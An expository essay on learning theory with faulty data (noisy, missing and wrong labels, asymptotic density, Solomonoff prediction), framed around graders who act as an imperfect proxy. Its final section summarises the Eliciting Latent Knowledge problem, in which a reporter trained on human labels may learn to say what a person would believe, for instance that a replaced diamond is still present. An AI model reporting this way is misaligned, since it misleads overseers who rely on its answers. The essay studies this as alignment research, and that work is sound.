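If at most k pairs are missing, two functions can fit the same stream if and only if they differ on at most k cases, since the stream must omit every case on which they differ. The limit is also k for noisy data, because the stream must contain both values for each of those cases, and one of them is false whichever function is the target. If at most k wrong verdicts replace right ones, the limit rises to 2k, as in error-correcting codes.

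If one program computes every candidate in a list of total functions, and any two candidates differ on more cases than the limit, a learner that knows k can always find the target. With missing pairs, the learner can use identification by enumeration. With noisy data or wrong verdicts, it outputs the first function in the list that disagrees with at most k distinct pairs in the stream. This works because every candidate except the target eventually disagrees with more than k pairs.

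So for functions in a computable list, finitely many errors are a problem only when they leave the target unidentifiable. The surprising results concern classes of functions that no program can list, and sets presented by text.

### Sets with one faulty item

Two infinite sets can share a text with at most k false items exactly when each has at most k members that the other lacks. The shared text then lists their union. The same condition applies when a text may have at most k missing items, except that the shared text lists their intersection. False and missing items therefore make the same pairs of infinite sets indistinguishable, but this does not determine which classes without such pairs are learnable.

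A single fault of either kind can prevent every algorithm from learning a class, even when no two sets in the class share a member. Let h be a permutation of the natural numbers. For each n, let Sₙ contain all the positive powers of the n-th odd prime and one tag, the number 2 to the power h(n). From a correct text, a learner can identify the set once it has seen one odd number and the tag.

Suppose the text contains all the powers of one odd prime and two tags, 16 and 512. Whether h gives 4 or 9 for that prime, the text has one false item. A learner produces the same hypotheses in both cases, so it can be right about at most one of these rearrangements. The same holds for any two rearrangements, so each learner can tolerate one false item for at most one h. Since there are uncountably many rearrangements and only countably many algorithms, there is some h for which no algorithm can tolerate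 one false item. The same argument applies if the tag is missing. The target is still identifiable, because the powers of the prime determine it once h is known, but no program can store all of such an h.

A class of sets can also be learnable with a false item in the data but not with a missing one. An example is the class containing the set E of even numbers and, for each m, the set Aₘ of the even numbers from 0 to 2m and the odd number 2m + 1. A₀ is {0, 1}, A₁ is {0, 2, 3} and A₂ is {0, 2, 4, 5}. With at most one false item, a learner succeeds if it outputs Aₘ whenever the data contain all of Aₘ and at most one other number, and outputs E otherwise. If the target is E and a false 5 appears, the learner may output A₂ for a while, but it never outputs A₂ again once 6 and 8 have appeared.

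If a text may omit one item, it may omit the odd number. A text for Aₘ can then list only 0, 2, …, 2m, and the argument of Gold's theorem applies. We present 0 until the learner outputs A₀, then 2 until it outputs A₁, then 4 until it outputs A₂, and so on. The whole stream is a correct text for E, but the learner never settles on an answer. The complete stream still identifies each target, since only Aₘ can produce a stream that stops at 2m, but the learner needed the odd number to distinguish Aₘ from E at a finite stage.

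Conversely, an algorithm can learn some classes of sets despite one missing item but not despite one false item. The known example is more intricate and uses sets that contain programs for themselves in several places. So for sets, neither kind of error is always more harmful than the other.

A false item can cause some learners to fail but not others. *String Extension Learning Despite Noisy Intrusions* (Wu and Heinz, 2023) discusses learners that build a grammar by collecting permitted fragments, such as pairs of adjacent letters, from the words they see. These learners never remove a fragment, so one false word containing a forbidden pair makes the grammar permanently wrong. Wu and Heinz change the rule so that the learner keeps a fragment only if its frequency exceeds a known noise rate. This works if every permitted fragment is common enough, but Gold's texts don't guarantee that. In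 one of their examples, a correct word occurs once and another correct word fills the rest of the text. The first word's frequency then falls towards 0, and the learner discards a fragment it should have kept.

### Functions with one missing value

Noise can also prevent function learning. The positive integers can be arranged in infinitely many infinite rows. Any function f then gives a function F that has the value f(x) at every number in row x. Each value of f occurs infinitely often in F, so finitely many errors cannot hide it. The number 0 is not in any row, so F(0) can encode other information.

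Let F(0) = 0 if f is zero from some point on, and let F(0) = 1 if f is self-describing and nonzero infinitely often. The class contains all functions F made in this way. With correct data, the learner reads F(0) and uses enumeration if it is 0, or the program number given by f's first value if it is 1.

If the stream contains both (0, 0) and (0, 1), the learner cannot use this switch. It would need a single method that learns both kinds of function, and no such method exists. The construction that defeats every learner of all total computable functions requires only that the learner succeed on functions that are zero from some point on, and the function it produces, on which the learner fails, can be made self-describing. One false pair therefore makes the class unlearnable, even though any two of its members differ at infinitely many inputs.

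A missing pair would have removed the switch just as well. Fulk and Jain found that missing data are strictly worse than noisy data for function learning. There is a short proof that they are at least as bad. If a noisy stream contains a false pair (n, y), the correct pair (n, f(n)) eventually appears too, so the learner can discard all the pairs for any n that has appeared with two values. If there are at most k false pairs, this leaves a stream of correct pairs with at most k missing. Any method that works despite k missing pairs can therefore be used when there are k false ones.

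For the other half, we need a class that an algorithm can learn from noisy data but not from data with one pair missing. Let F again repeat the values of f in its rows, where f can now be any total computable function. Let i be the smallest number of a program that computes f. Every program with a smaller number gives a wrong value or never halts on some argument. Let j be the smallest number such that each of these programs fails on some argument up to j. The value F(0) encodes the pair (i, j).

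Suppose (0, F(0)) is missing. The rest of F contains only copies of the values of f, which a learner given ordinary data about f could produce itself. An algorithm that learns this class could therefore be turned into one that learns every total computable function, which Gold proved impossible. No algorithm is guaranteed even to find a program that is right on all but finitely many cases.

Suppose instead that the stream contains every correct pair and any finite number of false ones. Only finitely many values appear for F(0), and one of them is correct. The learner estimates each f(x) by a majority vote among the distinct entries seen so far in row x, and these estimates eventually become correct. It rejects a candidate (i′, j′) while some program numbered below i′ appears to match f on all arguments up to j′.

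From some point on, the correct candidate always passes this test. A candidate with i′ greater than i eventually fails it, because program i is below i′ and matches f everywhere. The largest i′ among the remaining candidates is therefore i. The learner finds j similarly, as the smallest number the test does not rule out.

The difference is purely computational. Since any two members of the class differ infinitely often, a learner that could consult the full list of total computable functions would succeed with either kind of data.

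### Is commission the worse kind of error?

For functions, Fulk and Jain's result suggests that wrong verdicts are no worse than missing ones, but only because their noisy data still contain every correct pair. A false pair therefore conflicts with a correct one, and the learner can discard both values, which leaves only a gap.

When the proxy is a function, the learner faces no such conflict. In the last example, suppose the proxy is wrong only at 0, where it always gives the value 0. A learner that had only data about f could add the pair (0, 0) itself, so no algorithm succeeds with this proxy, just as none did when the pair was missing.

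A wrong verdict that replaces the correct one can be worse than a missing verdict. Suppose two candidates differ on exactly two cases. If one verdict is missing, the other case still decides between them. If one verdict is wrong, neither case may settle it, because the proxy can agree with one candidate on the first case and the other candidate on the second. The company's graders make this kind of error. So for functions, the claim that errors of commission are worse has some support when the wrong verdict replaces the correct one, but it is wrong when the correct verdict also appears in the stream.

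### False items that stop recurring

In Fulk and Jain's model, a false item can recur as often as a correct one. *Noisy Inference and Oracles* (Stephan, 1996) considers scientists who rely on computer simulations and discover their errors years later, when they repeat the work on better machines. In Stephan's model, a *noisy informant* for a function f presents every correct pair (n, f(n)) infinitely often, but for each n it presents false pairs only finitely often. The number of false pairs for a given n can be arbitrarily large, and infinitely many values of n may be affected.

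This would describe the company if its graders marked every answer repeatedly and eventually stopped making mistakes on each one, but not if they passed the same bad derivation every time.

The target is always identifiable in this model, even without a hypothesis class, because the correct value at n is the one that recurs for ever. But learning can still fail, even for a class that is easy to learn from correct data, such as the functions with values 0 and 1 that are zero from some point on. In round k, we present (k, 1) repeatedly, along with the pairs (n, 0) for all other n, until the learner outputs the function that is 1 only at k. It must do so eventually, since otherwise the round could go on for ever as correct data for that function. We then begin round k + 1. Each pair (k, 1) occurs only finitely often in the whole stream, so the stream is a noisy informant for "always 0", but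 the learner changes its hypothesis in every round.

Stephan proved that a class is learnable in the limit from an informant with this noise exactly when a learner with a *halting oracle* can learn it finitely, that is, with a single conjecture, from a correct informant. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program will ever halt.

A finite learner can be built from a noisy one. Once the finite learner has the correct values for the numbers below m, it searches for a finite sequence of pairs after which the noisy learner would keep its hypothesis under every continuation that has no false pairs for numbers below m. The oracle can check whether a sequence has this property, because a program that searches for a counterexample halts only if there is one. When the finite learner finds such a sequence, it outputs the noisy learner's hypothesis.

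The hypothesis is correct because one permitted continuation contains only correct data, and there the noisy learner must settle on the target. If no such sequence existed, we could keep making the noisy learner change its hypothesis, using false pairs only for larger and larger numbers. Inserting the correct pairs in between would give a noisy informant on which the learner never settles.

In the other direction, the noisy learner simulates the finite learner and its oracle. For each n, it treats the value that has appeared most often so far as correct. It also assumes that any program still running after s steps will never halt, and it increases s as data arrive. The finite learner needs only finitely many values and oracle answers before it makes its conjecture, and all of these eventually become correct.

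### How noise removes negative data

Stephan also proved that every class of sets learnable from a noisy informant is learnable from an ordinary text, which has no negative labels. The learner makes its own noisy informant by repeatedly labeling every number, with 1 if the number has appeared in the text so far and 0 if it has not. A member of the target may receive the label 0 at first, but only finitely often, and a non-member always receives 0. The learner can then run the method for a noisy informant on these labels.

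Case, Jain and Stephan (2000) write that the noise "in effect, destroys negative data". A label of 0 is final in an ordinary informant, but in a noisy one it may be an early mistake about a number that belongs to the target. A noisy informant can even be worse than an ordinary text. The class of finite sets is learnable from text but, as the rounds above showed, not from a noisy informant.

Texts can also be noisy. A *noisy text* for a set L contains every member of L infinitely often and has non-members at only finitely many positions. Stephan showed that no learner can learn a class from noisy texts if one set in it is a proper subset of another. As in the argument for tell-tales, some finite sequence stabilises the learner on the larger set. If the members of the smaller set follow, each repeated infinitely often, the learner stays with the larger set. But the whole sequence is a noisy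 text for the smaller set, because only the initial part can contain false items. For example, no learner can learn both the multiples of 4 and the multiples of 2 from noisy texts, although the greatest common divisor identifies either set from a correct text.

A class is learnable from noisy texts if it has a computable list of membership tests and none of its sets properly contains another. Stephan's learner keeps scores like the learner for the distance condition, but it gives a set one penalty point for each position in the text that holds a non-member of that set. Every wrong candidate lacks some member of the target, and that member appears infinitely often in the text, adding a point each time.

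For total functions presented through their pairs, a noisy text does no harm. It contains only finitely many false pairs, and each contradicts a correct pair that keeps recurring. The learner uses the longest run of recent data without a contradiction. Eventually this run starts after the last false pair, and the learner can treat it as correct data. A noisy informant, by contrast, may contain false pairs for infinitely many n, so it may have no last false pair.

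Case and colleagues report that a learner may need infinitely many mind changes to learn from noisy data what it could learn with one conjecture from noise-free data. One of Stephan's classes illustrates the problem. Let K be the set of all numbers x such that program x halts on input x. The class contains K and, for every x outside K, the set {x}.

From correct data, a learner needs only the first item x. It outputs a program that lists x and, if program x halts on x, also lists the rest of K. With a noisy text, the learner can do the same with the latest item, and all but finitely many of its hypotheses will be correct. But if the target is K, it outputs a different program for each new item. No algorithm can always settle on one correct program from noisy texts, because such an algorithm could be used to confirm that a program never halts.

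Restricting how the noise arises can make learning possible. Case and Jain (1998), in *Synthesizing Learners Tolerating Computable Noisy Data*, required that some program can generate the whole noisy stream. Any class with a computable list of membership tests, including the one Gold showed to be unlearnable, is then learnable from noisy texts in the behaviourally correct sense.

### Errors in the final hypothesis

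Errors in the data are different from errors in the learner's final hypothesis. An *anomaly* is a case on which the final hypothesis is wrong even though that hypothesis meets the success criterion. Anomalies can occur even with perfect data, and faulty data don't always lead to them, as the example of the even and odd numbers shows.

Aschenbach, Kötzing and Seidel (2018), in *Learning from Informants*, credit Jānis Bārzdiņš, and John Case and Carl Smith, with the result that allowing each additional anomaly makes more classes of functions learnable. They extend the result to sets presented by informant. A typical example for functions is the class of all total functions f for which program number f(0) is wrong on at most k + 1 cases. A learner that outputs f(0) learns this class with at most k + 1 anomalies, but no algorithm can learn it with at most k.

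A program for a function f can be wrong about a case by giving a wrong value, an anomaly of commission, or by never halting, an anomaly of omission. With correct data, a learner can remove anomalies of commission. It runs its hypothesis on each n in the stream, and if the program halts with a value other than f(n), the learner adds f(n) to a table of exceptions. If the original hypothesis gives only finitely many wrong values, the learner changes the table finitely often and settles on a program with no wrong values.

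This test cannot detect anomalies of omission, because the learner cannot in general tell at any finite stage whether a program will never halt or is merely slow. The learner could add every value it sees to the table, whether or not the program has halted. If the original program fails on only finitely many cases, the table eventually covers all of them, and every later hypothesis is correct. This is behaviourally correct learning, but it is not learning in Gold's sense, because the table keeps growing and the learner never settles on one program.

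Faulty data undermine the repair of wrong values. If the learner's hypothesis is already a program for the target but the proxy gives a wrong verdict on n, the learner adds the proxy's value to the table as a correction, which creates an anomaly of commission. If the proxy gives no verdict on n, the learner has no data to refute a wrong output there. In a noisy stream, where both values appear, the learner can detect that one of them is false but may not be able to determine which.

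A success criterion that allows anomalies can hide the harm done by a faulty proxy. No learner can identify the primitive recursive functions exactly if the proxy may be wrong on even one case. But suppose the criterion allows k anomalies and the proxy is wrong on at most k cases. The proxy is then also primitive recursive, so a learner can use enumeration to settle on a program for it. This learner meets the criterion even though its program repeats every one of the proxy's errors.

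## Proxies with infinitely many errors

A limit of k errors suits a proxy that goes wrong only a few times. The company's graders keep making errors, because long answers keep arriving and some faulty ones keep getting through. Jain argued that a finite limit is unreasonable when the target is infinite, such as the graph of a computable function. Most earlier studies had set such a limit, and the textbook chapter *Inaccurate Data* does too.

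A proxy can make infinitely many errors and still be right almost everywhere. Suppose it is wrong exactly on the perfect squares. It makes 10 errors on the first 100 cases, 100 on the first 10,000 and 1,000 on the first million, so the share of errors tends to 0. Yet a learner that tolerates at most k wrong verdicts must reject the target once it has seen k + 1 squares, however large k is.

### Noise, gaps and wrong verdicts

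Jain kept the division into noisy, incomplete and imperfect data but measured the amount of error in each by density. If the measure is upper density, a limit of *a* means that the set of faulty cases has upper density at most *a*. A case is faulty in noisy data if it has a false pair, in incomplete data if it has no pair, and in imperfect data if it has either fault. Jain proved several hierarchy theorems based on the density of errors, and several trade-offs between the density and the kind of errors.

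A class with two candidates shows how the density of errors interacts with their kind. Suppose the candidates differ on a set of density c. As with finitely many errors, gaps or noise can hide the target only by affecting every case in that set. A learner can therefore find the target as long as the affected cases have upper density below c. With noisy data, it chooses the candidate that matches the data on the smallest case in the set for which only one of the two values has appeared so far. For a proxy that gives one verdict per case, the limit is c/2, as in the distance condition. Since c can be any number between 0 and 1, raising the permitted density of errors always makes some class unlearnable.

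A proxy may also be silent on some cases and wrong on others. Suppose the silent cases have upper density at most u, the wrong ones have upper density at most e, and any two candidates are at distance at least c. The target is identifiable if u + 2e is less than c. This is because a proxy compatible with two candidates must be silent or wrong about at least one of them wherever they differ, and such cases have upper density at most u + 2e. In the worst case, a wrong verdict does as much damage as two missing ones. For example, if the candidates differ on half of all cases, the graders could leave 30 per cent of answers unmarked and misjudge 9 per cent, and the target would still be identifiable. If they left the same share unmarked but misjudged 10 per cent, their verdicts could fit two candidates equally well.

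The learner that counts penalties needs a small change because it can no longer wait for each verdict in turn. At every stage s, it recounts from the verdicts received so far, giving a candidate one penalty point for each n up to s for which those verdicts contradict the candidate on more than a fraction (c − u)/2 of the first n cases. Missing verdicts never count against a candidate. The target's total stops growing because (c − u)/2 is greater than e, while every wrong candidate's total grows without limit.

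### A class that tolerates gaps below one case in ten

Gaps can also prevent every algorithm from learning the target, even though the target remains identifiable. An example is a class that combines two constructions from earlier sections, the fast-growing blocks from k! to (k + 1)! − 1 and the switch between two methods of learning.

Let f be either a function that is zero from some point on or a self-describing function that is nonzero infinitely often. Assign each block to a number x so that every x gets infinitely many blocks. The function F equals f(x) throughout the blocks assigned to x, except at multiples of 10, where it is 0 if f is of the first kind and 1 if f is of the second. The class contains all such functions F.

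Suppose the proxy is never wrong but is silent on a set of upper density below 0.1. The proxy must then give a verdict on some multiple of 10, so the learner finds out which kind of function f is. It must also give a verdict on some non-multiples of 10 in every late block, because they make up nine tenths of the block and a late block contains almost all the numbers up to its end. The learner therefore eventually sees every value of f, learns f by the appropriate method, and constructs F from it.

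Now suppose the proxy gives no value at exactly the multiples of 10. The remaining data contain only copies of the values of f, and without the switch no algorithm can learn both kinds of function. But the data still determine the target, because any two members of the class differ on a set of upper density at least 0.9. Replacing the multiples of 10 with other sets gives a similar separation between any two densities below one half.

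### Why a limit on density has to be assumed

A finite sample cannot bound the density of errors. However many of the first million answers graders get wrong, they may get all of the rest wrong or none of them. A random sample gives a good estimate of the error rate among the answers it was drawn from, such as all answers of up to ten pages, but it gives no information about longer answers without a further assumption. The sample can't be drawn uniformly from all answers, because there are infinitely many and no probability distribution gives every natural number the same chance.

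Even an auditor who knows the true verdict on every answer and compares it with the graders' verdict may be unable to settle in the limit whether the upper density of errors exceeds 0.1. Suppose the graders are right until the auditor says that it does not, then wrong on every case until their running error rate has passed 0.2 and the auditor says that it does, and that they keep alternating in this way. Each phase must end, because if it went on forever the density would be 0 or 1, and the auditor would eventually have to give the answer that ends the phase. The auditor therefore changes their answer infinitely often, although the upper density is at least 0.2.

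A designer who relies on a density limit assumes something that no finite amount of data can confirm or refute. A limit that applies from a stated case onward is easier to test. Suppose the claim is that the running error never exceeds 10 per cent after the first thousand cases. No finite amount of data can confirm this, but a single later count above 10 per cent refutes it, so an auditor will eventually find out if it is false.

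### Silent rules and wrong rules

The hard instances of a problem may be rare, so computability theorists study rules that are right almost everywhere. Jockusch and Schupp (2010), in *Generic Computability, Turing Degrees, and Asymptotic Density*, compare two ways an algorithm can fall short. A set is *generically computable* if some algorithm answers membership questions correctly on a set of density 1 and runs forever on all other inputs. A set is *coarsely computable* if some algorithm answers on every input and is right on a set of density 1.

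Jockusch and Schupp (2016), in *Asymptotic Density and the Theory of Computability*, illustrate generic computability with a partial algorithm for a problem that Emil Post proved undecidable in 1946. Given a finite list of pairs of words, the problem is to decide whether one can pick pairs, with repetitions allowed, so that the first words joined together spell the same string as the second words joined together. In any solution, one word of the first pair picked must begin with the other. The algorithm therefore answers "no" if the list has no such pair, and otherwise gives no answer. Among instances with at most 20 pairs of words of at most 20 letters each, it leaves fewer than one in a thousand unanswered.

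In *Dense computability, upper cones, and minimal pairs*, Astor, Hirschfeldt and Jockusch (2018) describe the two shortcomings as errors of omission and commission, and add two more notions.

| Notion | What the algorithm may do on a set of density 0 |
|---|---|
| Effectively densely computable | Announce that it has no answer |
| Generically computable | Run for ever without answering |
| Coarsely computable | Give a wrong answer |
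| Densely computable | Run for ever or give a wrong answer |

An algorithm that announces it has no answer is more useful than one that gives no output, since the latter may still be computing. Astor and colleagues note that some sets are both generically and coarsely computable but not effectively densely computable.

### Neither notion implies the other

Jockusch and Schupp proved that a set can be coarsely computable without being generically computable, and vice versa. In most of their proofs, they divide the positive integers into sets R₀, R₁, R₂, …, where Rₖ consists of the numbers divisible by 2ᵏ but not by 2ᵏ⁺¹. R₀ consists of the odd numbers, R₁ consists of 2, 6, 10 and so on, and Rₖ has density 1/2ᵏ⁺¹.

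A set that contains all of Rₖ if program k halts on input k, and none of Rₖ otherwise, is coarsely but not generically computable. For each n in Rₖ, a coarse algorithm runs program k on input k for n steps and accepts n if the program has halted by then. This gives the wrong answer for only finitely many n in each Rₖ. For any j, all but finitely many of the errors therefore lie in the union of Rⱼ, Rⱼ₊₁ and so on, which has density 1/2ʲ. Since j can be as large as we like, the errors have density 0. A generic algorithm would have to answer correctly on at least one member of every Rₖ, because Rₖ has positive density. We could then find out whether program k halts on input k by running the algorithm on all members of Rₖ in parallel until it answered for one of them. No algorithm can decide this for every k, so the set is not generically computable.

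The opposite case needs a set that every total program gets wrong on a set of positive upper density. We can build such a set together with its generic algorithm, using each Rₑ to defeat program e. The algorithm chooses a large s and withholds answers on the members of Rₑ between s and s² while running program e on all of them. Meanwhile, it answers "no" on the other members of Rₑ. If program e eventually gives a verdict on every withheld number, the algorithm gives the opposite verdicts and chooses a new range beyond all the numbers considered so far.

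If program e always halts, it is wrong about the set on infinitely many stretches. Each stretch contains nearly all the members of Rₑ up to s², so the program's errors have upper density at least 1/2ᵉ⁺¹. If program e fails to halt somewhere, at most one stretch in Rₑ remains unanswered forever, and each stretch is finite. The unanswered numbers therefore have density 0, for the same reason as the errors in the previous example, and it doesn't matter whether the set contains them.

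However, the two notions are not symmetrical. Hirschfeldt and colleagues show that if a set is generically computable, then for every positive ε there is an algorithm that always answers and whose errors have upper density at most ε. A program can list the inputs on which the generic algorithm answers. By a theorem of Downey, Jockusch and Schupp, any set that a program can list contains a decidable subset whose lower density is less than ε below that of the full set. The new algorithm gives the generic algorithm's answers on this subset and outputs "no" everywhere else.

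No such replacement exists in the other direction. Jockusch and Schupp adapt a construction of Post's to build a set A of density 0 that shares a member with every infinite set that a program can list. For each e, they put into A the first number greater than e² that program e lists, if there is one. At most e members of A are smaller than e², so A has density 0 and the rule "always no" is right on a set of density 1. If an algorithm is never wrong about A, the numbers it answers "no" to form a set that a program can list and that shares no member with A, so there are only finitely many of them. The numbers it answers "yes" to all lie in A, so the algorithm answers only on a set of density 0.

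### A cautious and an overconfident proxy

One can read a generic algorithm as a cautious proxy, which gives no answer where it might be wrong, and a coarse algorithm as an overconfident one. This is an interpretation, since Jockusch and Schupp were studying how hard a set is to compute, and their setting doesn't involve learning a target from the algorithm's answers.

A learner can rule out every candidate that contradicts a cautious proxy's verdict, whereas an overconfident proxy's verdict might be wrong. A worst-case guarantee can also hold with twice as many gaps in a cautious proxy as errors in an overconfident one. But for a target like Post's set, a proxy that is never wrong gives almost no verdicts.

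Neither kind of proxy has to be informative. For any set A of natural numbers, let the target be the set of all 2ⁿ with n in A. A proxy that outputs "no" for every number that is not a power of 2, and gives no answer for the powers of 2, is never wrong and answers on a set of density 1. It fits every one of these uncountably many targets. Jockusch and Schupp also note that always answering "no" is a coarse algorithm for deciding which words represent the identity in any infinite, finitely generated group. They say that coarse computability has no practical value in providing algorithms, although it measures how computable a set is.

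The company has the same problem. If it lists all strings by length, correct answers are probably a vanishing share of the list, because most long strings are gibberish. Graders who rejected everything would then be right on a set of density 1. An approximately right rule is valuable only if the cases that matter are common in the list, and the density of the cases it gets right does not measure whether they are.

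The pattern of gaps can also carry information. For example, if the graders left unmarked only answers with a subtle mistake, a learner that knew this could treat each unmarked answer as a rejection. Gerdes (2025), in *Comparing Notions of Dense Computability on $\omega^{\omega}$ and $2^{\omega}$*, studies descriptions that may answer "dunno" on a set of density 0 and are correct everywhere else. Suppose a function f encodes useful information in its values on a set U. If a description answers on infinitely many members of U, one algorithm can read the information from those answers. If it answers on only finitely many, a different algorithm can use the fact that all but finitely many members of U are gaps. Gerdes calls this a fundamental difference from coarse descriptions, which don't show where their errors are.

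### Hypotheses that are right on most cases

A learner's final hypothesis can also be approximately right. The textbook chapter *Inference of Approximations* motivates this with Imre Lakatos's claim that most scientific theories are "born refuted" and succeed despite an ocean of anomalies. Recoding the experiments could make the anomalies finite in number, for instance by treating all X-ray experiments as a single one whose result does not matter. The chapter argues that this only hides Lakatos's point, and that it is better to use success criteria that permit infinitely many anomalies.

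Such criteria become trivial without some restriction on where the anomalies fall. A single program can, for every i, run program i on each number in Rᵢ. If program i computes the target, this program is correct on all of Rᵢ, a set of positive density. A learner could output this program without using any data, and it would agree with every computable function on infinitely many inputs.

In 1986, James Royer introduced criteria that fix the permitted density a in advance and require the learner to settle on one program whose anomalies have upper density at most a. These criteria form a hierarchy in which a larger a makes more classes learnable, but not all of them. For any total computable function f, let F have the value f(k) throughout the block from k! to (k + 1)! − 1. If a hypothesis about F has anomalies of upper density below 1/2, a majority vote in each block recovers f(k) for all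 but finitely many k, and no algorithm can learn every total computable function with only finitely many errors.

Anomalies with a low density can still occur in long runs. Suppose that, for every k, a hypothesis is wrong on the k numbers from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ + k − 1. Its anomalies have density 0, but its runs of consecutive errors grow without bound. Royer therefore also considered *uniform density*, which is measured over every sufficiently long interval, not only those that start from 0. The perfect squares still have density 0 by this stricter measure, because an interval of m numbers contains at most √m + 1 of them, but the long runs do not, because they fill arbitrarily long intervals.

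Uniform density, like ordinary density, depends on how one numbers the cases. Suppose the even numbers encode the results of an experiment and the target is 0 on all odd numbers. Then the hypothesis "always 0" is right at least half of the time, whatever the results are. If the results are encoded only at the powers of 2, and the target is 0 everywhere else, the same hypothesis is right on a set of density 1.

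In another kind of approximation, the learner can keep improving its hypotheses forever. *Combining Models of Approximation with Partial Learning* (Gao, Stephan and Zilles, 2015) builds on a model of this kind that Fulk and Jain proposed in 1994. In their model, the hypotheses must eventually become and stay right on each case, and there must be a single infinite set of cases on which every hypothesis is right from some point on. Fulk and Jain found one learner that approximates every total computable function in this sense. Gao and colleagues strengthened the result so that, from some point on, each hypothesis is also wrong on only finitely many cases. One learner can do this for every total computable function because it doesn't have to settle on one program.

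Their learner receives correct data. If it receives a computable proxy's labels instead, it approximates the proxy, so in every case where the proxy is wrong, all but finitely many of the learner's hypotheses are wrong too. If the proxy's errors have density 0, each late hypothesis is still right about the target on a set of density 1. But the same is true of the proxy, so by this measure the learner does no better than the proxy.

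## Whether the learner settles on the proxy or the target

Gao and colleagues' learner learns the proxy's errors because it fits whatever labels it receives. Most machine-learning systems do the same, since developers train them to predict their labels as well as possible. If the labels come from a proxy, whether the system learns the proxy or the target depends largely on how hard the proxy's errors are to predict.

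### Predicting the graders

Suppose the learner receives the graders' verdicts in the order 0, 1, 2, … and, before each one, estimates the probability that they will pass the answer. A Bayesian learner starts by giving each candidate a weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1. It predicts with the weighted average of the candidates' predictions. After each verdict, it multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to that verdict, then rescales the weights. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a version that uses every program as a candidate and gives a program of L bits the weight 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter programs get more weight.

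If a program of L bits computes the proxy, this learner favours the wrong prediction at most L times. The probabilities it gave to the actual verdicts so far have a product of at least 2⁻ᴸ, because the proxy's program alone contributes that much. The product at least halves each time the learner gives the actual verdict a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most L times. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a slightly looser bound of about 1.4 times L.

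If a 1,000-bit program computes the graders' verdicts, the learner mispredicts at most 1,000 of them, however long the stream runs. On every other answer that the graders get wrong, the learner favours the same wrong verdict. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents this kind of convergence as a strength of Solomonoff's method, since the predictions approach the true source of the data whenever that source is computable, but here the source is the proxy.

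A strong initial preference for the target only delays the learner from settling on the proxy. A candidate that predicts the target's verdicts with certainty has weight 0 after the proxy's first error. The candidate "the target, with each verdict wrong with probability 0.1" lasts longer. In the earlier example, the target accepts the even numbers and the proxy wrongly rejects the multiples of 10. The noisy candidate gives the first hundred verdicts a probability of 0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰, or about 2⁻⁴⁷, while the proxy's program gives them probability 1, so the noisy candidate loses about 0.47 bits per case relative to the proxy. Even if the noisy candidate starts with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the proxy's weight, the proxy overtakes it after about 2,130 cases.

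Solomonoff's predictor is not computable, and Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that computable approximations to it do not always converge. The result doesn't depend on such approximations, because for a computable list of total functions f₀, f₁, f₂, …, a learner can give fᵢ the weight 2⁻⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ and compute its predictions to any precision. If the proxy is fₖ, the same argument shows that the learner favours the wrong prediction at most k + 1 times.

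### The cost of an exception

One can also compare the proxy and the target by how many bits each needs to describe the data. A two-part description consists of a rule and a list of the cases that break it. The learner chooses the pair with the shortest total length and outputs the rule. It can therefore output the target even though the data contain errors, as long as listing the errors takes few bits.

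Suppose the description lists each exception in binary, with an extra bit after each digit to show whether another digit follows. A number with d binary digits then takes 2d bits. The alternative is to turn the target into the proxy by adding a rule that generates the errors, such as "except the multiples of 10". Suppose such a rule takes 60 bits, whichever errors it describes.

| Proxy's errors | List after 100 cases | List after 1,000 cases | Error that takes the list past 60 bits |
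|---|---|---|---|
| Only 0, 10 and 20 | 20 bits | 20 bits | None |
| Powers of 2 | 56 bits | 110 bits | 128 |
| Perfect squares | 90 bits | 488 bits | 49 |
| Multiples of 10 | 108 bits | 1,786 bits | 60 |

The list grows with every error, but the rule stays the same size however many errors it covers. In the last three rows, the learner switches from the target to the proxy after seven or eight errors. The density of the errors makes little difference. When the errors fall on the powers of 2, which have density 0, the learner still switches at the eighth error.

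In the first row, the learner settles on the target as its rule because the proxy's errors stop before the list of exceptions grows too long. The rule and the list together still reproduce the proxy exactly, so the designer must discard the list to recover the target. A neural network has no separate list to discard, because it stores what it has learned about the rule and the exceptions in the same weights.

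### Errors without a pattern

Now suppose the errors are random, with each verdict wrong independently with probability 0.1. No short rule generates them, so every description of the data needs extra bits to encode them. The shortest description states the target and an error rate, then uses about 0.47 bits per case to record the errors. A rival that differs from the target on half of all cases would disagree with half of the verdicts, so it would need a full bit per case.

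The Bayesian learner now converges to the target, by the same theorem under which it converged to the proxy. The data come from "the target with 10 per cent noise", so the probability the learner assigns to the target's verdict approaches 0.9, and from some point on the learner always favours that verdict.

It matters whether anything the learner can recognise predicts the graders' errors, not whether the graders would repeat an error if they saw the same answer again. Suppose that, among derivations of more than ten pages, the graders pass every sound one and 70 per cent of the faulty ones. A learner that can't tell sound derivations from faulty ones can't predict which faulty ones fail. A learner that can tell them apart does best by predicting "pass" for all of them, so its favoured verdict is wrong on every long faulty derivation. Its probabilities still distinguish the two, at 1 for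 the sound ones and 0.7 for the faulty ones, but the designer would have to know to check them.

Limited computing power can keep a learner on the target in the same way. Suppose a cipher with a secret 100-bit key determines which verdicts are wrong. A short rule then describes the errors, and Solomonoff's predictor would adopt it after a few thousand cases. A learner that cannot search through 2¹⁰⁰ keys cannot distinguish the errors from random noise, so it stays with the target.

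### What is true and what a human would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case in which a learner that understands people can easily predict the errors. An AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One part, the predictor, works out what a camera will show after a given series of actions. A second part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The designers train the reporter on scenarios simple enough for people to be confident of the answers.

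Two reporters would do well in this training. The *direct translator* answers by converting what the predictor has inferred into human terms. The *human simulator* answers by predicting what a person would conclude from watching the video. If a thief replaces the diamond with a fake and the video looks normal, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is there. The translator is the target, the human labels are the proxy, and the agreement set contains the scenarios that people judge correctly.

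Christiano and colleagues note that if the labellers ever make a mistake, training will favour the simulator, which copies the mistake. They mostly set this problem aside, because the simulator and the translator score equally well even when the labels are perfect. They then look for a penalty that would favour the translator, and for each one they try to construct a case where it fails.

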